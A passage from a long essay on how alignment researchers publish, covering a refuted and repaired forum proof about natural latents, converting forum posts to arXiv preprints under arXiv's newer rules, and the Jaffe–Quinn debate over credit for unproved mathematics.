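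Publishing openly helped, but the check also depended on two people having weeks set aside to study this theory. Few forum proofs get that kind of attention, and the infra-Bayesian proofs, for example, drew no comments.

### Two repairs

On 31 October 2025 Lorell posted a proof that resampling does work if one measures errors by Jensen–Shannon divergence. This compares P and Q with their average, M:

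JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

Neither P nor Q can be more than twice M for any outcome, so the logarithms can't grow without limit as they did with the detectors. The square root of this divergence is also a true distance (a direct route is never longer than a detour), so the geometric argument needs no approximation. If the redundancy errors start at ε₁ and ε₂, resampling reduces the first to zero and keeps the second at or below (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)². When both start at ε, this limit is 9ε, the same as in the failed theorem.

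This did not restore the main theorem about deterministic latents, which Wentworth and Lorell had stated in terms of KL divergence. Lorell wasn't sure whether they should change the measure throughout their work. Gillen and Harwood kept looking for counterexamples to the main theorem and found none. In January 2026 they posted partial progress towards a proof.

Lorell proved the conjecture in August 2026, after about a month of work with AI systems, in a form that the proof checker Lean could verify. The proof shows that for any two variables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has total error at most 1,771 times that of the best stochastic one. A reader who had independently written a formal statement of the conjecture before the announcement confirmed that the proof covered that version too. This confirmation is valuable because a proof checker can't check whether a formal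 statement matches what its author meant.

A factor of 1,771 is too large for most uses. A stochastic latent with a total error of 0.001 guarantees only that a deterministic one exists with an error below 1.77, more than twice the uncertainty in a fair coin toss (0.69). Other contributors have since cut the factor to 96, which lowers that bound to 0.096. Numerical searches suggest that the true factor is about 2.

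The preprint of *Natural Latents* appeared on 4 September 2025, after the faulty proof and before its refutation. The refutation removed a reason to think that the preprint's deterministic latents were common enough to be useful, but it did not refute the preprint's theorem about translating between agents. A reader later proved that theorem independently in *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*.

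### Errors in refereed mathematics

A well-known error in refereed mathematics took far longer to settle. Around 1990 Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a theorem about the algebraic description of geometric shapes. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted a preprint on arXiv arguing that the theorem could not be true. He did not identify the faulty step, so other mathematicians could not easily tell which side was wrong. Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, wrote in a 2014 essay that he had remained convinced of the theorem until the autumn of 2013.

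Gillen and Harwood's objection was easier to accept because they supplied both a counterexample that anyone could run and the line where the proof failed. The proof was also short and used fairly elementary probability, and its authors replied straight away. A journal referee who spent the same 20 hours might well have found the mistake before publication. Neither case is evidence of how often errors go unnoticed on forums or in journals.

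### What the finder can put on a CV

A referee who finds a fatal error before publication normally gets no public credit, because the report is confidential and the paper may never appear. The referee can list the journal on a CV, but not the mistake they caught. Someone who finds an error after publication can get more credit by writing a counterexample paper, as Simpson did. If the original authors publish a correction instead, the finder may get only a line of thanks.

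Gillen and Harwood received much more visible credit than a referee would. Their names are on a dated public comment, and Lorell named them in the posts announcing both repairs. They do not seem to have received any prize money. The bounties were for settling conjectures, and the counterexample disproved only a step in the sponsors' proof.

For an alignment organisation, that thread is close to the evidence hiring managers told MATS they wanted. It shows two people distrusting a result they had hoped to build on, doing the tedious work of ruling out a bug, and then helping Wentworth and Lorell look for a repair. Wentworth and Lorell could also write an informed reference for either of them.

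A department with criteria like those at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs would count none of it as a refereed publication. Gillen and Harwood could have written up the counterexample as a paper, but a journal would have had little reason to publish the refutation of a theorem that appeared only on a forum. Their best route to a refereed publication was probably to prove the corrected theorem themselves, but Lorell proved it first.

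## Turning a forum post into an arXiv preprint

An author who wants a citable paper without waiting for referees can rewrite a forum post as a preprint. In August 2022 a LessWrong user proposed that alignment researchers do this much more often. The user thought that most posts fell below arXiv's standards but that many research posts would fit in there. Submitting one, the user estimated, could take less than an hour if everything went well. Some commenters who had tried turning posts into preprints said they had spent more than a hundred hours on it.

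### Which posts, and what they would gain

The proposal's theoretical examples were mostly long prose arguments. Joe Carlsmith's report on existential risk from power-seeking AI had reached arXiv, more than a year after it first came out. Ajeya Cotra's report on AI timelines and Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* were not on arXiv, but the user thought they should be. The other examples were experiments on neural networks, and none of the proposal's examples was mainly a proof.

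The main promised benefit was more readers, since people who find a preprint on Google Scholar are more likely to read it if others have cited it. People writing machine-learning papers or Wikipedia articles may also be more comfortable citing arXiv than a forum. The user suspected that a preprint would also protect priority better, but wasn't sure.

David Manheim, who has written for both forums and journals, pushed to turn a post by Scott Garrabrant of MIRI into a paper. The post was about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim for it. Manheim reported that the paper collected 7 citations in its first year and about 50 more by August 2022, while two other posts converted in the previous year had none that Google had indexed. It is hard to say how much arXiv contributed to these counts without knowing how often people would have cited the original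 posts.

A former research consultant gave a better reason to expect new readers. When summarising evidence for governments and companies, the consultant had almost always left out anything not listed in Google Scholar or similar databases. Others doubted that many researchers search that way. One commenter in a related discussion guessed, without giving data, that a careful forum post gets about ten times as many readers as a paper that took the same effort. The consultant and this commenter could both be right, since a preprint may add a few readers who would never see the forum.

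### From post to submission

The first step is to typeset the post in LaTeX, the system that arXiv prefers and most mathematicians use. A paper that looks like an ordinary conference paper is less likely to attract a moderator's attention. Someone nearly finished a tool for exporting LessWrong posts as academic-looking PDFs, then shelved it.

The author then chooses a subject category. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, advised putting philosophical pieces in Computers and Society and technical work on deep learning in a category such as Machine Learning. arXiv also has a statistical category for readers interested in theory. David Holmes, who had 28 papers on arXiv but none in computer science, warned that some categories attract more junk and get stricter moderation. In mathematics, the category with this problem is General Mathematics. A paper listed in several categories must satisfy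 the moderators of each.

A newcomer may then need an endorsement before a moderator decides whether to post the paper. Holmes usually spent less than 15 minutes on a submission and had never had a problem. That time covers only submitting a finished paper, so it excludes nearly all the work of converting a post.

### Hours spent on conversion

The most detailed figures concern a post by Issa Rice about the reasons people give for working on agent foundations. Manheim encouraged Rice to turn it into a paper and helped write it. Manheim guessed that the conversion had taken about 100 hours, but Rice had logged 89 hours, and Manheim then recalled spending a further 20 to 60. Manheim revised the total to nearly 150 hours, which is the top of the 109 to 149 hour range that their figures give.

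| Work | Original work | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Rice's post on agent foundations | Under 20 hours of writing, by Rice's guess | 89 hours logged by Rice, plus 20 to 60 estimated by Manheim |
| Garrabrant's post on Goodhart's law | Well under 300 hours, plus about 50 of comments and discussion | About 100 hours, shared by Manheim, Garrabrant and helpers |
| A report from MTAIR, a project to model the risks of advanced AI | 1,000 to 3,000 hours | A few dozen hours of editing, for a couple of thousand dollars |

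Rice's conversion took at least five times as long as writing the post, though Rice had done most of the reading and thinking earlier, for MTAIR. The MTAIR report was easy to convert, partly because the team didn't move it to LaTeX and used screenshots for the diagrams.

Manheim thought that much of the time spent on Rice's paper had improved it, because it went into further writing, figures and citations. In Manheim's view, changing to a more scholarly style and struggling with page margins and a LaTeX drawing package added nothing of substance. Neither author recorded how many hours went to each task, so the amount of wasted time is unknown.

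Hendrycks suggested that a post that took less than 300 hours to create probably shouldn't go on arXiv. Rice's paper took far less time, unless one counts the earlier reading, and arXiv accepted it. A post built around a theorem might need less work than Rice's did, since its formulas are usually in LaTeX already, but finding and citing related literature would still take time.

### Rejected posts and unaffiliated authors

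Neel Nanda printed a forum post to a PDF and submitted it to arXiv. The post was about grokking, in which a neural network suddenly starts to do well on new examples long after it has memorised its training data. arXiv rejected the PDF as a "blog post", a type of content it doesn't accept. Nanda also paid someone about $200 to produce a LaTeX version, which arXiv rejected without explanation. According to one commenter, the arXiv moderator Thomas Dietterich had liked the research itself.

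Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience, wrote a series of posts on brain-like AI and hired someone to convert it into a preprint. arXiv rejected it without giving a reason. Byrnes suspected that the reason was the single-column layout, the casual tone and funny pictures, or the unusual mix of subjects with little mathematics. Byrnes then put the work on another repository.

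Another commenter complained that arXiv's moderators were especially hostile to independent researchers without a doctorate, took weeks to decide, gave no explanations and allowed no appeal. The commenter thought second-tier journals were easier to get into. Manheim had posted papers to arXiv without an affiliation and had no trouble, even with one that Manheim later considered badly researched. But the Goodhart paper is poor evidence of how arXiv treats unaffiliated researchers, because Manheim's co-author was affiliated with MIRI.

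arXiv does now allow appeals, though it may first require a conventional journal to accept the paper. The complaint about explanations is fairer, since even decisions on appeals come without feedback. arXiv's defence is that moderation is not peer review. It does expect a neutral tone and properly prepared sections and references. Greg Morrisett of arXiv told FQxI, an institute for research on the foundations of physics, that "if it looks and smells like a scientific paper, we're likely to accept it". That accounts for Nanda's first rejection better than for the second.

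In January 2026 an independent researcher complained to arXiv that its endorsement rule puts outsiders at a disadvantage, and proposed a provisional route in which arXiv staff could review a first submission. According to the researcher's *Open Letter* (2026), arXiv did not engage with the argument and answered "we cannot make exceptions", even after the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation.

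These cases can't show whether arXiv rejects unaffiliated authors more often than university researchers with similar papers, but its endorsement rule does treat the two groups differently. arXiv says endorsement confirms that contributors belong to the scientific community and costs much less than peer review. It also says people who can't get an endorsement may still use their own websites or submit to journals.

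### New rules since October 2025

In 2022, Holmes told newcomers that an academic email address would probably exempt them from needing an endorsement. But since January 2026, arXiv has required new authors to find an endorser even if they have such an address (Gault, 2026). Authors may also need a new endorsement for each additional category (*Math Endorsement*), so a theorist who has posted in computer science could need one to post in mathematics.

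The change brings newcomers at universities closer to the position of outsiders, but a doctoral student can still ask a supervisor for an endorsement, while an outsider may have to write to strangers. arXiv tells authors not to email large numbers of potential endorsers, and at least one astronomer refuses all such requests because there are too many to sort through. PhilSci-Archive, a preprint archive for the philosophy of science, now also requires newcomers to find an endorser unless they are graduate students or current or former academic researchers, so outsiders who write conceptual papers can't avoid the problem by posting there.

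A second change affects conceptual work more directly. In *Attention Authors* (2025), arXiv announced that it would take computer science review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Moderators had previously accepted such papers at their discretion. arXiv said, as quoted by HKUST Library, that AI tools had made papers fast and easy to write, especially those that report no new research. 404 Media first implied that arXiv had stopped taking any computer science papers still under review, then corrected its story.

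Theorists can still post a paper with a new theorem before any referee has seen it. But most of the conceptual examples in the 2022 proposal would probably count as position papers or reviews today, and so might Rice's. A post arguing that a popular definition of "agent" is wrong would probably have to be accepted by a refereed venue first, while a proof that no agent can satisfy the definition would not. Moderators can also reclassify papers, so choosing a different subject category may not avoid this requirement.

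Researchers affiliated with a university can deposit conceptual work in a university repository instead. The Stanford Digital Repository, for example, immediately gives Stanford authors a DOI, a permanent identifier for citing the work.

The monthly limit that arXiv introduced in October 2026 will affect fewer theorists. September's submissions had produced almost 9,000 support tickets, and Boboris described the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Dietterich, who now chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a small proportion of authors were submitting many poor papers, which took up so much of the moderators' time that good papers could be delayed for days or weeks.

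Besides the limit of two submissions a month, no author may have more than three active at once. Avasthi (2026), who criticized the policy, noted that rejected submissions count towards the monthly limit and objected that the limit ties the pace of publication to volunteers' spare hours rather than to how much science people are doing. Few theorists write 24 papers a year, but someone with ten old posts to convert would need five months to submit them.

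The limit applies to the person who submits, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out, so co-authors can take turns. But the limit would hamper an idea that several commenters liked in 2022, paying one person to convert and submit everybody's best posts, because that person could now submit only two a month. arXiv also tells endorsers not to endorse people who submit on behalf of others.

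AI systems can now do much of the typesetting and restyling that Manheim regarded as wasted time. Authors must disclose significant use of these tools and take responsibility for everything in the paper. They can lose access to arXiv for a year if a paper contains clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as a reference to a paper that doesn't exist (CERN Courier, 2026). Research integrity experts welcomed this rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). An author who uses AI to convert a post should check every citation by hand.

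### Manheim and Byrnes on the value of papers

In 2023 David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, argued on LessWrong that safety researchers outside universities should write their work up properly and try to publish it at machine-learning venues. Manheim and Byrnes debated this in the comments.

Byrnes first noted that papers take time, and that whether one is worth writing depends on the person and the project. Byrnes saw no reason to assume that nearly everyone was making the mistake of publishing too little. Manheim thought there was a reason, because most of the benefit of a publication goes to other people, and researchers who consider only what they themselves gain and lose will publish too little. Manheim argued that if the goal is aligned AI, they should consider how much the field would gain.

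Byrnes replied that incentives also push the other way. Researchers get grants, jobs and status for visible signs of progress, so they are tempted to spend too much time producing those signs and too little making progress. Academics often complain that colleagues split results into too many papers or exaggerate how new the results are.

Byrnes then separated three kinds of work: figuring things out, explaining them to others who worry about AI risk, and explaining them to machine-learning researchers. Byrnes thought the field might already be doing slightly too much of the third. Academics such as Krueger would keep doing it anyway, and good ideas would reach other researchers through them. Byrnes also thought that, for some projects, getting results into a conference would cut a researcher's other output by half or more, particularly if it changed what they chose to study. Byrnes drew a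 comparison with climate science, saying that most climate modellers should spend most of their time improving models with other modellers, in their own jargon.

Byrnes also suggested that a forum post without alignment jargon might reach as many machine-learning researchers as a conference paper would, in far less time. If readers want something they can cite, he said, the author can put a paper on arXiv without peer review.

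Manheim agreed about arXiv and recommended it as a start, but did not accept that forum authors could judge their own progress so well. Authors can easily believe they are advancing the field when referees would quickly show that they are repeating research they have never heard of. Many forum posts are also less clear than they should be, and authors who wrote more clearly for colleagues would need less extra work to publish. Manheim worried most about people who have never written a refereed paper, because they can't properly judge whether publishing is worth the effort and may never be able to move to academic venues if they don't learn how to write one.

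Byrnes replied from the experience of two years of full-time alignment work with no refereed neuroscience papers. Byrnes was confident that far more neuroscientists knew the ideas than if the same hours had gone into papers. Byrnes wrote posts with neuroscientists in mind, emailed researchers with questions about their work, and asked for their comments before publishing anything about it. Some said Byrnes might be the first person other than referees and close collaborators to read their paper closely.

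Manheim answered that Byrnes was unusually proactive and had a doctorate, and that an early-career researcher without a doctorate would find it harder to be taken seriously. Manheim added that most people on the forums would do better if they engaged with outsiders as Byrnes did, but conceded that learning to write papers might take beginners more effort than Manheim had assumed.

The hours recorded elsewhere are closer to Byrnes's estimate for conference papers than to the estimate for preprints. A researcher who works 1,800 hours a year and finishes three projects would spend a quarter of the year turning them all into preprints at 150 hours each. Turner spent several hundred hours rewriting the power-seeking paper for NeurIPS. At 300 hours each, three such rewrites would take half the year.

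The infra-Bayesianism posts support Manheim's point about duplication, because economists had published an equivalent update rule 27 years earlier. But Wentworth's review of the power-seeking post raised a deeper objection than anything Turner reported from the referees. Forum readers can be excellent critics, but they are less likely than referees to know a literature that the author has missed. Byrnes's approach therefore suits researchers who already know whom to write to in the relevant field. Beginners usually don't, and for them Manheim's advice is better.

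### Krueger's three reasons and the argument from speed

Krueger's post gave three reasons that safety researchers had offered for staying away from machine-learning venues, which Transformer later repeated:

1. They already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.
2. They didn't know how to write machine-learning papers.
3. They were too busy, and nobody wanted to do it.

Krueger presented these reasons as a stylised account of a few conversations, so they don't show how common each reason is. Krueger answered the first by pointing to unknown readers with useful expertise, and the second by suggesting that researchers learn or hire help. Krueger concluded from the third that funders should require publishable results. A commenter objected that thousands of academics already work under that condition and asked what a dozen more would change.

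Krueger also speculated that not publishing protects researchers from competition, because newcomers have to talk to the people who know the subject. Others found this implausible, since anybody can read the forum. One critic thought it much more likely that researchers exaggerate the downsides of publishing because writing in an academic style is boring. The critic still agreed with Krueger that more people should publish, partly because time was running out.

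Others see the shortage of time as a reason to write less. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects human-level AI to take off within two years might think "We can't be standing around writing," but he did not say whether that view was right. Marius Hobbhahn complains instead about waiting for referees, saying that even fast conferences take about three months.

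A preprint solves Hobbhahn's problem, the three months, but not Hilton's, because the author still has to do the writing. On a two-year horizon, 150 hours is about 4 per cent of the working time left. That is worth spending if the paper brings in one capable collaborator, but not if nobody outside the forum reads it. The argument against writing the paper is strongest for a researcher who would otherwise be running urgent experiments. A theorist who leaves a proof half explained may save little time overall, since anyone who wants to build on it must work out the rest.

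Adam Gleave, who founded the safety research organisation FAR.AI, gave Transformer a different reason to stop at a preprint. Machine-learning researchers have usually seen the important papers on Twitter before the conference, so someone who mainly wants influence has less reason to submit. This reasoning applies to authors who already have an audience. An unknown theorist's preprint may get no attention, whereas submitting to a conference guarantees at least a few readers, the referees.

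### What a tenure committee gets from a preprint

A preprint has a Google Scholar entry and a citation count. It also gives a tenure committee's outside reviewers a dated, permanent text in a familiar format, with references that show how the result relates to other work. Reviewers are more likely to read a preprint closely than a forum thread, especially if they have never used the forum.

The committee still has no assurance that the theorem is correct or important, and the paper does not count as refereed under criteria like those at UCCS. Morrisett warned in the FQxI interview that journalists often treat a paper as official because it is on arXiv. Mathematicians are less likely to make that mistake, but a dean from another field might.

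Computer science position papers and reviews are now a partial exception, because a journal or conference should already have accepted any that were posted to arXiv after October 2025. The tenure committee can count that acceptance directly, though, so the arXiv copy adds nothing to the tenure file except easier access to the paper.

For a candidate with a new theorem, the preprint is most useful as a draft of the refereed paper. Posting it does not rule out submitting to COLT, and reusing its explanations and citations in the submission will save time. An author who plans to submit there can avoid reformatting the paper by using the conference's template from the start.

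## The Jaffe–Quinn dispute over credit for unproved mathematics

Mathematicians have no agreed way to divide the credit when one person makes an idea public in a lecture, preprint or forum post and someone else proves it, sometimes years later. Their fullest argument about this began when *Theoretical Mathematics* (1993), by the Harvard mathematical physicist Arthur Jaffe and the Virginia Tech topologist Frank Quinn, proposed rules for mathematical work that has not yet been proved.

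The *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* printed Jaffe and Quinn's article in July 1993 and the replies in 1994. Michael Atiyah and 14 others wrote short comments in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* (1994), and William Thurston wrote a long essay. The selection of respondents favoured dissent. The editor, Richard Palais, explained in *Editor's Column* (1994) that he had sent advance copies to people the article named, sometimes critically, and to others with known views.

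### How an unproved claim can stop work

Jaffe and Quinn wrote the article because string theorists, above all Edward Witten, had begun to produce striking statements about knots and curved spaces by methods that nobody could justify mathematically. Some mathematicians were starting to copy their style. Jaffe and Quinn wanted the ideas but feared the side effects of this style. They compared proof in mathematics to experiment in physics, where theorists and experimenters had formed separate communities by about 1900 and each needed the other. Mathematics had no such division, because the same person was normally expected to guess a result and prove it.

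Most of Jaffe and Quinn's cautionary tales concern brilliant people whose ideas turned out to be right. In his 1895 paper on topology, the study of properties that shapes keep when stretched or bent, Henri Poincaré claimed more than he proved, and the subject took 15 or 20 years to take off. The Italian school of algebraic geometry "collapsed after a generation of brilliant speculation". In 1954 Andrei Kolmogorov announced that certain regular motions in mechanics survive small disturbances, but most readers could not turn his outline into a proof. Vladimir Arnold and Jürgen Moser published complete proofs in 1959 and 1962.

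Jaffe had been involved in one such case. In 1973 Roland Dobrushin and Robert Minlos announced a proof that phase transitions, abrupt changes like freezing, occur in quantum field theory. Jaffe had been working on the same problem with James Glimm and Thomas Spencer. Two years later, when no proof had appeared, the three resumed their work and eventually found two proofs. Dobrushin and Minlos later retracted their announcement.

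Jaffe and Quinn explained the damage mainly in terms of credit. Mathematicians don't usually reward two people for the same result. Once someone has taken full credit for a theorem without proving it, anyone who supplies the proof is credited only with filling in details, which may take years and bring little recognition. Ambitious people therefore work elsewhere, and the proof stays missing, which blocks any work that depends on it. Jaffe and Quinn called such a field a dead area. If the first person had called the statement a conjecture, whoever proved it would have been credited with solving an open problem.

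Openly conjectural programmes have indeed occupied mathematicians for decades. One of Jaffe and Quinn's success stories was the Langlands programme, a web of conjectures linking number theory to the mathematics of waves. Lynch (2024) reports in *Progress towards a grand unified theory of mathematics* that nine mathematicians led by Dennis Gaitsgory had proved a geometric version of its central conjecture in five papers totalling more than 800 pages, which is much more than filling in Langlands's details.

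The cautionary tales are better evidence of delay than of its cause. Readers may have stayed away because the credit had already been claimed, because they couldn't tell which statements to trust, or because they couldn't follow the argument. In Poincaré's case, there may not have been much delay. Morris Hirsch, a topologist at Berkeley, replied that Poincaré had met the standards of his time and had corrected his errors when a doctoral student pointed them out, and that 15 years was not long in a more leisurely age.

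### The proposed rules

Jaffe and Quinn wanted authors to say plainly when they had no proof. They proposed that speculative papers use "conjecture" instead of "theorem", "predict" instead of "show", and "supporting argument" instead of "proof". Ideally, the title would contain a word like "speculative", so that readers would see the warning even in another paper's reference list. They argued that with these safeguards, journals could publish speculative papers openly.

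Jaffe and Quinn also wanted journals to stop printing announcements of results unless a journal had already accepted the full paper. Authors could still circulate announcements informally to establish priority.

Jaffe and Quinn also proposed that whoever supplied the rigorous work should receive "a major share of credit" for the final result. Authors would have to either give complete proofs or agree to share the credit.

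Editors can enforce rules about wording when a paper arrives, but they have much less control over how much credit other mathematicians will give, years later, to two people who contributed different parts of a result.

### Atiyah, Schwarz and Gray

Atiyah, a leading geometer, agreed that authors should distinguish proofs from heuristic arguments, which make a claim plausible without proving it. But he didn't think the prover should automatically get the main credit. He thought credit should depend on the relative weight of the ideas in the conjecture and the techniques in the proof. For example, William Hodge developed a theory connecting calculus on a curved space with the shape of that space, but his proof of the central result was faulty. Better analysts supplied correct proofs, yet mathematicians still gave Hodge the credit because his insight mattered more than the flaw in his proof.

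The mathematical physicist Albert Schwarz liked the idea of labels but thought Jaffe and Quinn's were too crude. In 1987 Schwarz had conjectured that the Jones polynomial, a formula that helps to tell knots apart, could come from quantum field theory. A year later Witten gave a heuristic proof and went much further in a paper that hundreds of others built on. Schwarz considered his own contribution negligible beside Witten's, but under Jaffe and Quinn's rules both would have been labelled conjectures.

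Schwarz therefore proposed several labels. A "pretheorem" would be a statement known to become a true theorem under at least one set of technical details, while a "conjecture" would rest only on examples or analogies. Authors could also add standard notes, for instance that filling the gaps should need no essentially new ideas, or that their methods could not produce a rigorous proof.

Schwarz saw no reason to promise a major share of the credit in advance to whoever supplies the proof. In some parts of quantum field theory, a rigorous proof is often a hundred times harder than the heuristic argument, but elsewhere a careful student could complete the proof. A fixed rule for dividing credit would be unfair in one case or the other.

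Jeremy Gray, a historian of mathematics, objected that authors can label a gap only if they know about it. As far as Gray knew, everyone in the cautionary tales had done their best to publish correct statements, so they would have called their results theorems under the new rules too. A referee who shares the author's intuition may not see the gap either.

Gray also worried about authors who know their work is unproved. If such work had a respectable category, a good mathematician might publish without trying as hard as possible to find a proof, despite often being as likely as anyone to find one.

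In *Response to Comments on "Theoretical Mathematics"* (1994), Jaffe and Quinn denied that labeling speculation as speculation would suppress it. They argued that the most powerful mathematicians can sort good work from bad for themselves, but that most people have to rely on the literature. This is a strong argument for labels, but it doesn't answer Gray's point about honest mistakes.

### Why people left foliations

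Jaffe and Quinn had also criticised Thurston, who won a Fields Medal in 1982. They wrote that the proof of his best-known theorem had never been published in full and that for many researchers the claim had become a roadblock. Thurston answered in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) by describing two subjects, one that researchers left after his early theorems and one that grew. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people who quote the essay often forget that Thurston was defending his own work.

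The subject that mathematicians left was foliations. A foliation divides a space into layers that fit together smoothly, like the stripes in a fabric. The surface of a doughnut has a foliation made of parallel circles, but the surface of a ball has none. Lines of latitude, for example, shrink to points at the poles. Thurston proved that a closed space of any dimension has a foliation with layers one dimension smaller exactly when its Euler characteristic is zero. For a surface, this is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces in any division into polygons. It is 0 for the surface of a doughnut and 2 for the surface of a ball.

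Laudenbach and Papadopoulos (2019), in *W. P. Thurston and French Mathematics*, write that Thurston solved all the major open problems in foliation theory between about 1970 and 1975. Mathematicians began advising one another to stay out of the field, and graduate students stopped choosing it. The foliations group at Orsay, near Paris, eventually disappeared.

Thurston thought the subject still had good questions. He blamed his papers, which he had written in a conventional, formidable style for readers who already shared his background. Few did, and newcomers found the key proofs too hard to learn. He also blamed his assumption that people wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject for themselves and needed credit for theorems of their own.

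This account partly supports Jaffe and Quinn, because mathematicians did leave when they saw little credit to be had. It also partly contradicts them, because Thurston had proved these theorems and published at least the most important ones, so labelling unproved work would not have helped. Someone who takes all the credit can drive others out of a field just as thoroughly with complete proofs as without them. Thurston's explanation is a recollection, though, and it doesn't show whether the difficult papers or the shortage of credit drove more people away.

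### What Thurston did differently with hyperbolic geometry

Thurston turned next to three-manifolds, spaces in which every small region looks like ordinary three-dimensional space. In the mid-1970s he conjectured that every such space splits, in a standard way, into pieces that each have one of eight kinds of geometry. The most important kind is hyperbolic geometry, in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. Two or three years later he proved the theorem that Jaffe and Quinn complained about, which establishes the conjecture for Haken manifolds, a large class of spaces that can be cut into balls along suitable surfaces.

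Few topologists then knew any hyperbolic geometry. At a 1980 workshop at Bowdoin College, Thurston could explain some parts of the proof to the topologists in two minutes, but the analysts needed an hour's lecture first, and for other parts the reverse was true. He concentrated on teaching people the ideas behind the proof rather than on writing it out in full. He mailed course notes every couple of months to a list that grew to about 1,200 people. Readers called the notes inspiring but said their seminars had spent three weeks working out the details of a single section.

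Thurston was also slow to state or publish proofs of all the theorems he could prove. In his words, this "left room for many other people to pick up credit", and they found new proofs that led to further mathematics.

Laudenbach and Papadopoulos describe several people who worked out proofs of Thurston's theorems. Members of a seminar at Orsay spent 1976–77 reconstructing his theory of surfaces from notes that gave definitions, pictures and results. They got stuck on one step and finished only after Thurston joined them at a meeting in 1978, but the book they published in 1979 inspired many young topologists. Adrien Douady and John Hubbard wrote out the proof of another Thurston theorem, which circulated from 1984 and appeared in print in 1993. Jean-Pierre Otal's book on part of the theorem for three-manifolds became a standard reference.

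So mathematicians can earn a reputation by filling in the details of someone else's theorem, which Jaffe and Quinn thought unlikely. But Armand Borel, who disliked most of their article, agreed with them that the lack of full proofs had probably harmed Thurston's programme. Laudenbach and Papadopoulos also wrote as admirers and recorded only the people who persevered.

Younger mathematicians would also find Thurston's approach hard to copy. He became a full professor at Princeton at 27 and admitted he felt no strong need to compete for more credit. Someone looking for a first permanent job can't easily leave theorems for others to prove.

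### Understanding instead of a count of theorems

Thurston argued more broadly that mathematicians should judge their work by how far it helps people understand mathematics, not by how many theorems it adds. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken caused controversy when they used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Thurston thought this was because people wanted to understand why the result was true, and had little to do with doubts about it.

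Papers convey that understanding poorly. Within a specialty, one person can often explain a new proof to another in minutes, using gestures and sketches. A talk on the same proof takes an hour, and a paper runs 15 or 20 pages and takes several hours or days to read. People outside the specialty may get nothing from any of these. Thurston therefore wanted more recognition for teaching ways of thinking. He compared mathematicians to a football team, where one or two players score but nobody judges the rest only by their goals. He thought that Jaffe and Quinn, in dividing people into speculators and provers, still treated theorems as the only product.

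Jaffe and Quinn replied that Thurston had underrated written proof. Thurston had cited Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts believed because of its main ideas long before they could check the details. Jaffe and Quinn pointed out that the details were still inconclusive in December 1993. Experts found the gap in the proof only by going through the written argument. Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired it in 1994, so the experts had been right to trust the approach.

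Thurston's aim is good, but he gave no method for measuring understanding, and a hiring committee can compare lists of theorems much more easily. Notes that reach 1,200 people are visible evidence of a contribution, but most explaining leaves no such record.

### Who benefits from a label

A later dispute fits Jaffe and Quinn's fears better than most of their own examples. In 1996 Kenji Fukaya and Kaoru Ono announced a complete proof of the Arnold conjecture, a central problem in symplectic geometry. Few people could follow it. According to Quanta Magazine's *A Fight to Fix Geometry's Foundations* (2017), most researchers spent the following years on problems that didn't depend on it. In 2012 Dusa McDuff and Katrin Wehrheim argued that the approach was right but the paper contained important errors. Fukaya and his collaborators responded with more than 400 pages of papers.

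The two sides then disagreed about credit. Fukaya said that the original proof had been complete and that McDuff and Wehrheim had added no significant new ideas. Helmut Hofer, another specialist, thought they had resolved problems at a much higher level than that.

Jaffe and Quinn's labels would not have prevented this, for the reason Gray gave. Fukaya was willing to admit gaps, as he had in a long paper in the mid-1990s, but he believed this proof had none. Mohammed Abouzaid, a symplectic geometer then at Columbia, thought two or three rounds of good refereeing would have fixed the paper.

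When authors do know that a proof is missing, labelling the claim as unproved preserves credit for whoever finds the proof. Grigori Perelman proved Thurston's full conjecture about three-manifolds in 2002, and nobody could say that he had merely completed Thurston's proof, because Thurston had always called the general statement a conjecture. Thurston lost little credit by doing so, since mathematicians still attach his name to the conjecture. An author with a weaker reputation, or with a nearly complete argument that readers will take for a guess, could lose more. Schwarz's finer labels would reduce that loss.

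Promising the prover a major share is riskier. Suppose a mathematician has an argument with one small gap and expects to need a year to close it. If she publishes the argument and labels it incomplete, a rival might close the gap in a month and claim most of the credit. She would do better to keep quiet, or to call the result a theorem despite the gap. The credit rule would then discourage the honest labeling that the proposal also requires. Under Atiyah's standard, the rival would get credit for a month's work.

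But mathematicians who would spend years on a missing proof need some reason to trust that standard. The physicist Daniel Friedan thought they already had one, because mathematicians give substantial credit for a proof that is difficult, original or fruitful. The Fukaya dispute suggests that experts don't always agree on which proofs qualify.

Mathematicians have also been able to share credit for a result without first labelling it as unproved. Kolmogorov did not present his announcement as a conjecture, yet the resulting theory is called KAM, after Kolmogorov, Arnold and Moser. Hodge also gave no warning about his proof, and he kept most of the credit.

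Physicists have used another standard. The Wheeler–DeWitt equation is an attempt to describe the whole universe in quantum terms. Blum, Rickles and Thébault (2026) argue in *That Damned Equation* that its form was implicit in an equation Asher Peres wrote in 1962. In their account, John Wheeler and Bryce DeWitt got the credit because they gave the equation a physical meaning and rules that allowed some first calculations. Mathematicians still can't define the equation properly. If that history is right, physicists gave credit for making the idea usable rather than for stating it first or proving it.

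A field can therefore label claims as proved or unproved without deciding how to divide the credit, and several of those who replied in 1994 wanted this. Atiyah and Schwarz accepted the distinction between proved and unproved claims but rejected an automatic preference for the prover. Christopher Zeeman applauded the call to separate theorems from conjectures but deplored the idea of separating the people who make them. The same applies to labelled but unrefereed work, including a forum post that opens with an epistemic-status note. Readers can use the label to decide how far to trust a claim, but they still have to judge how to divide credit between its author and whoever proves it.

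## Epistemic-status notes and posting rules on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

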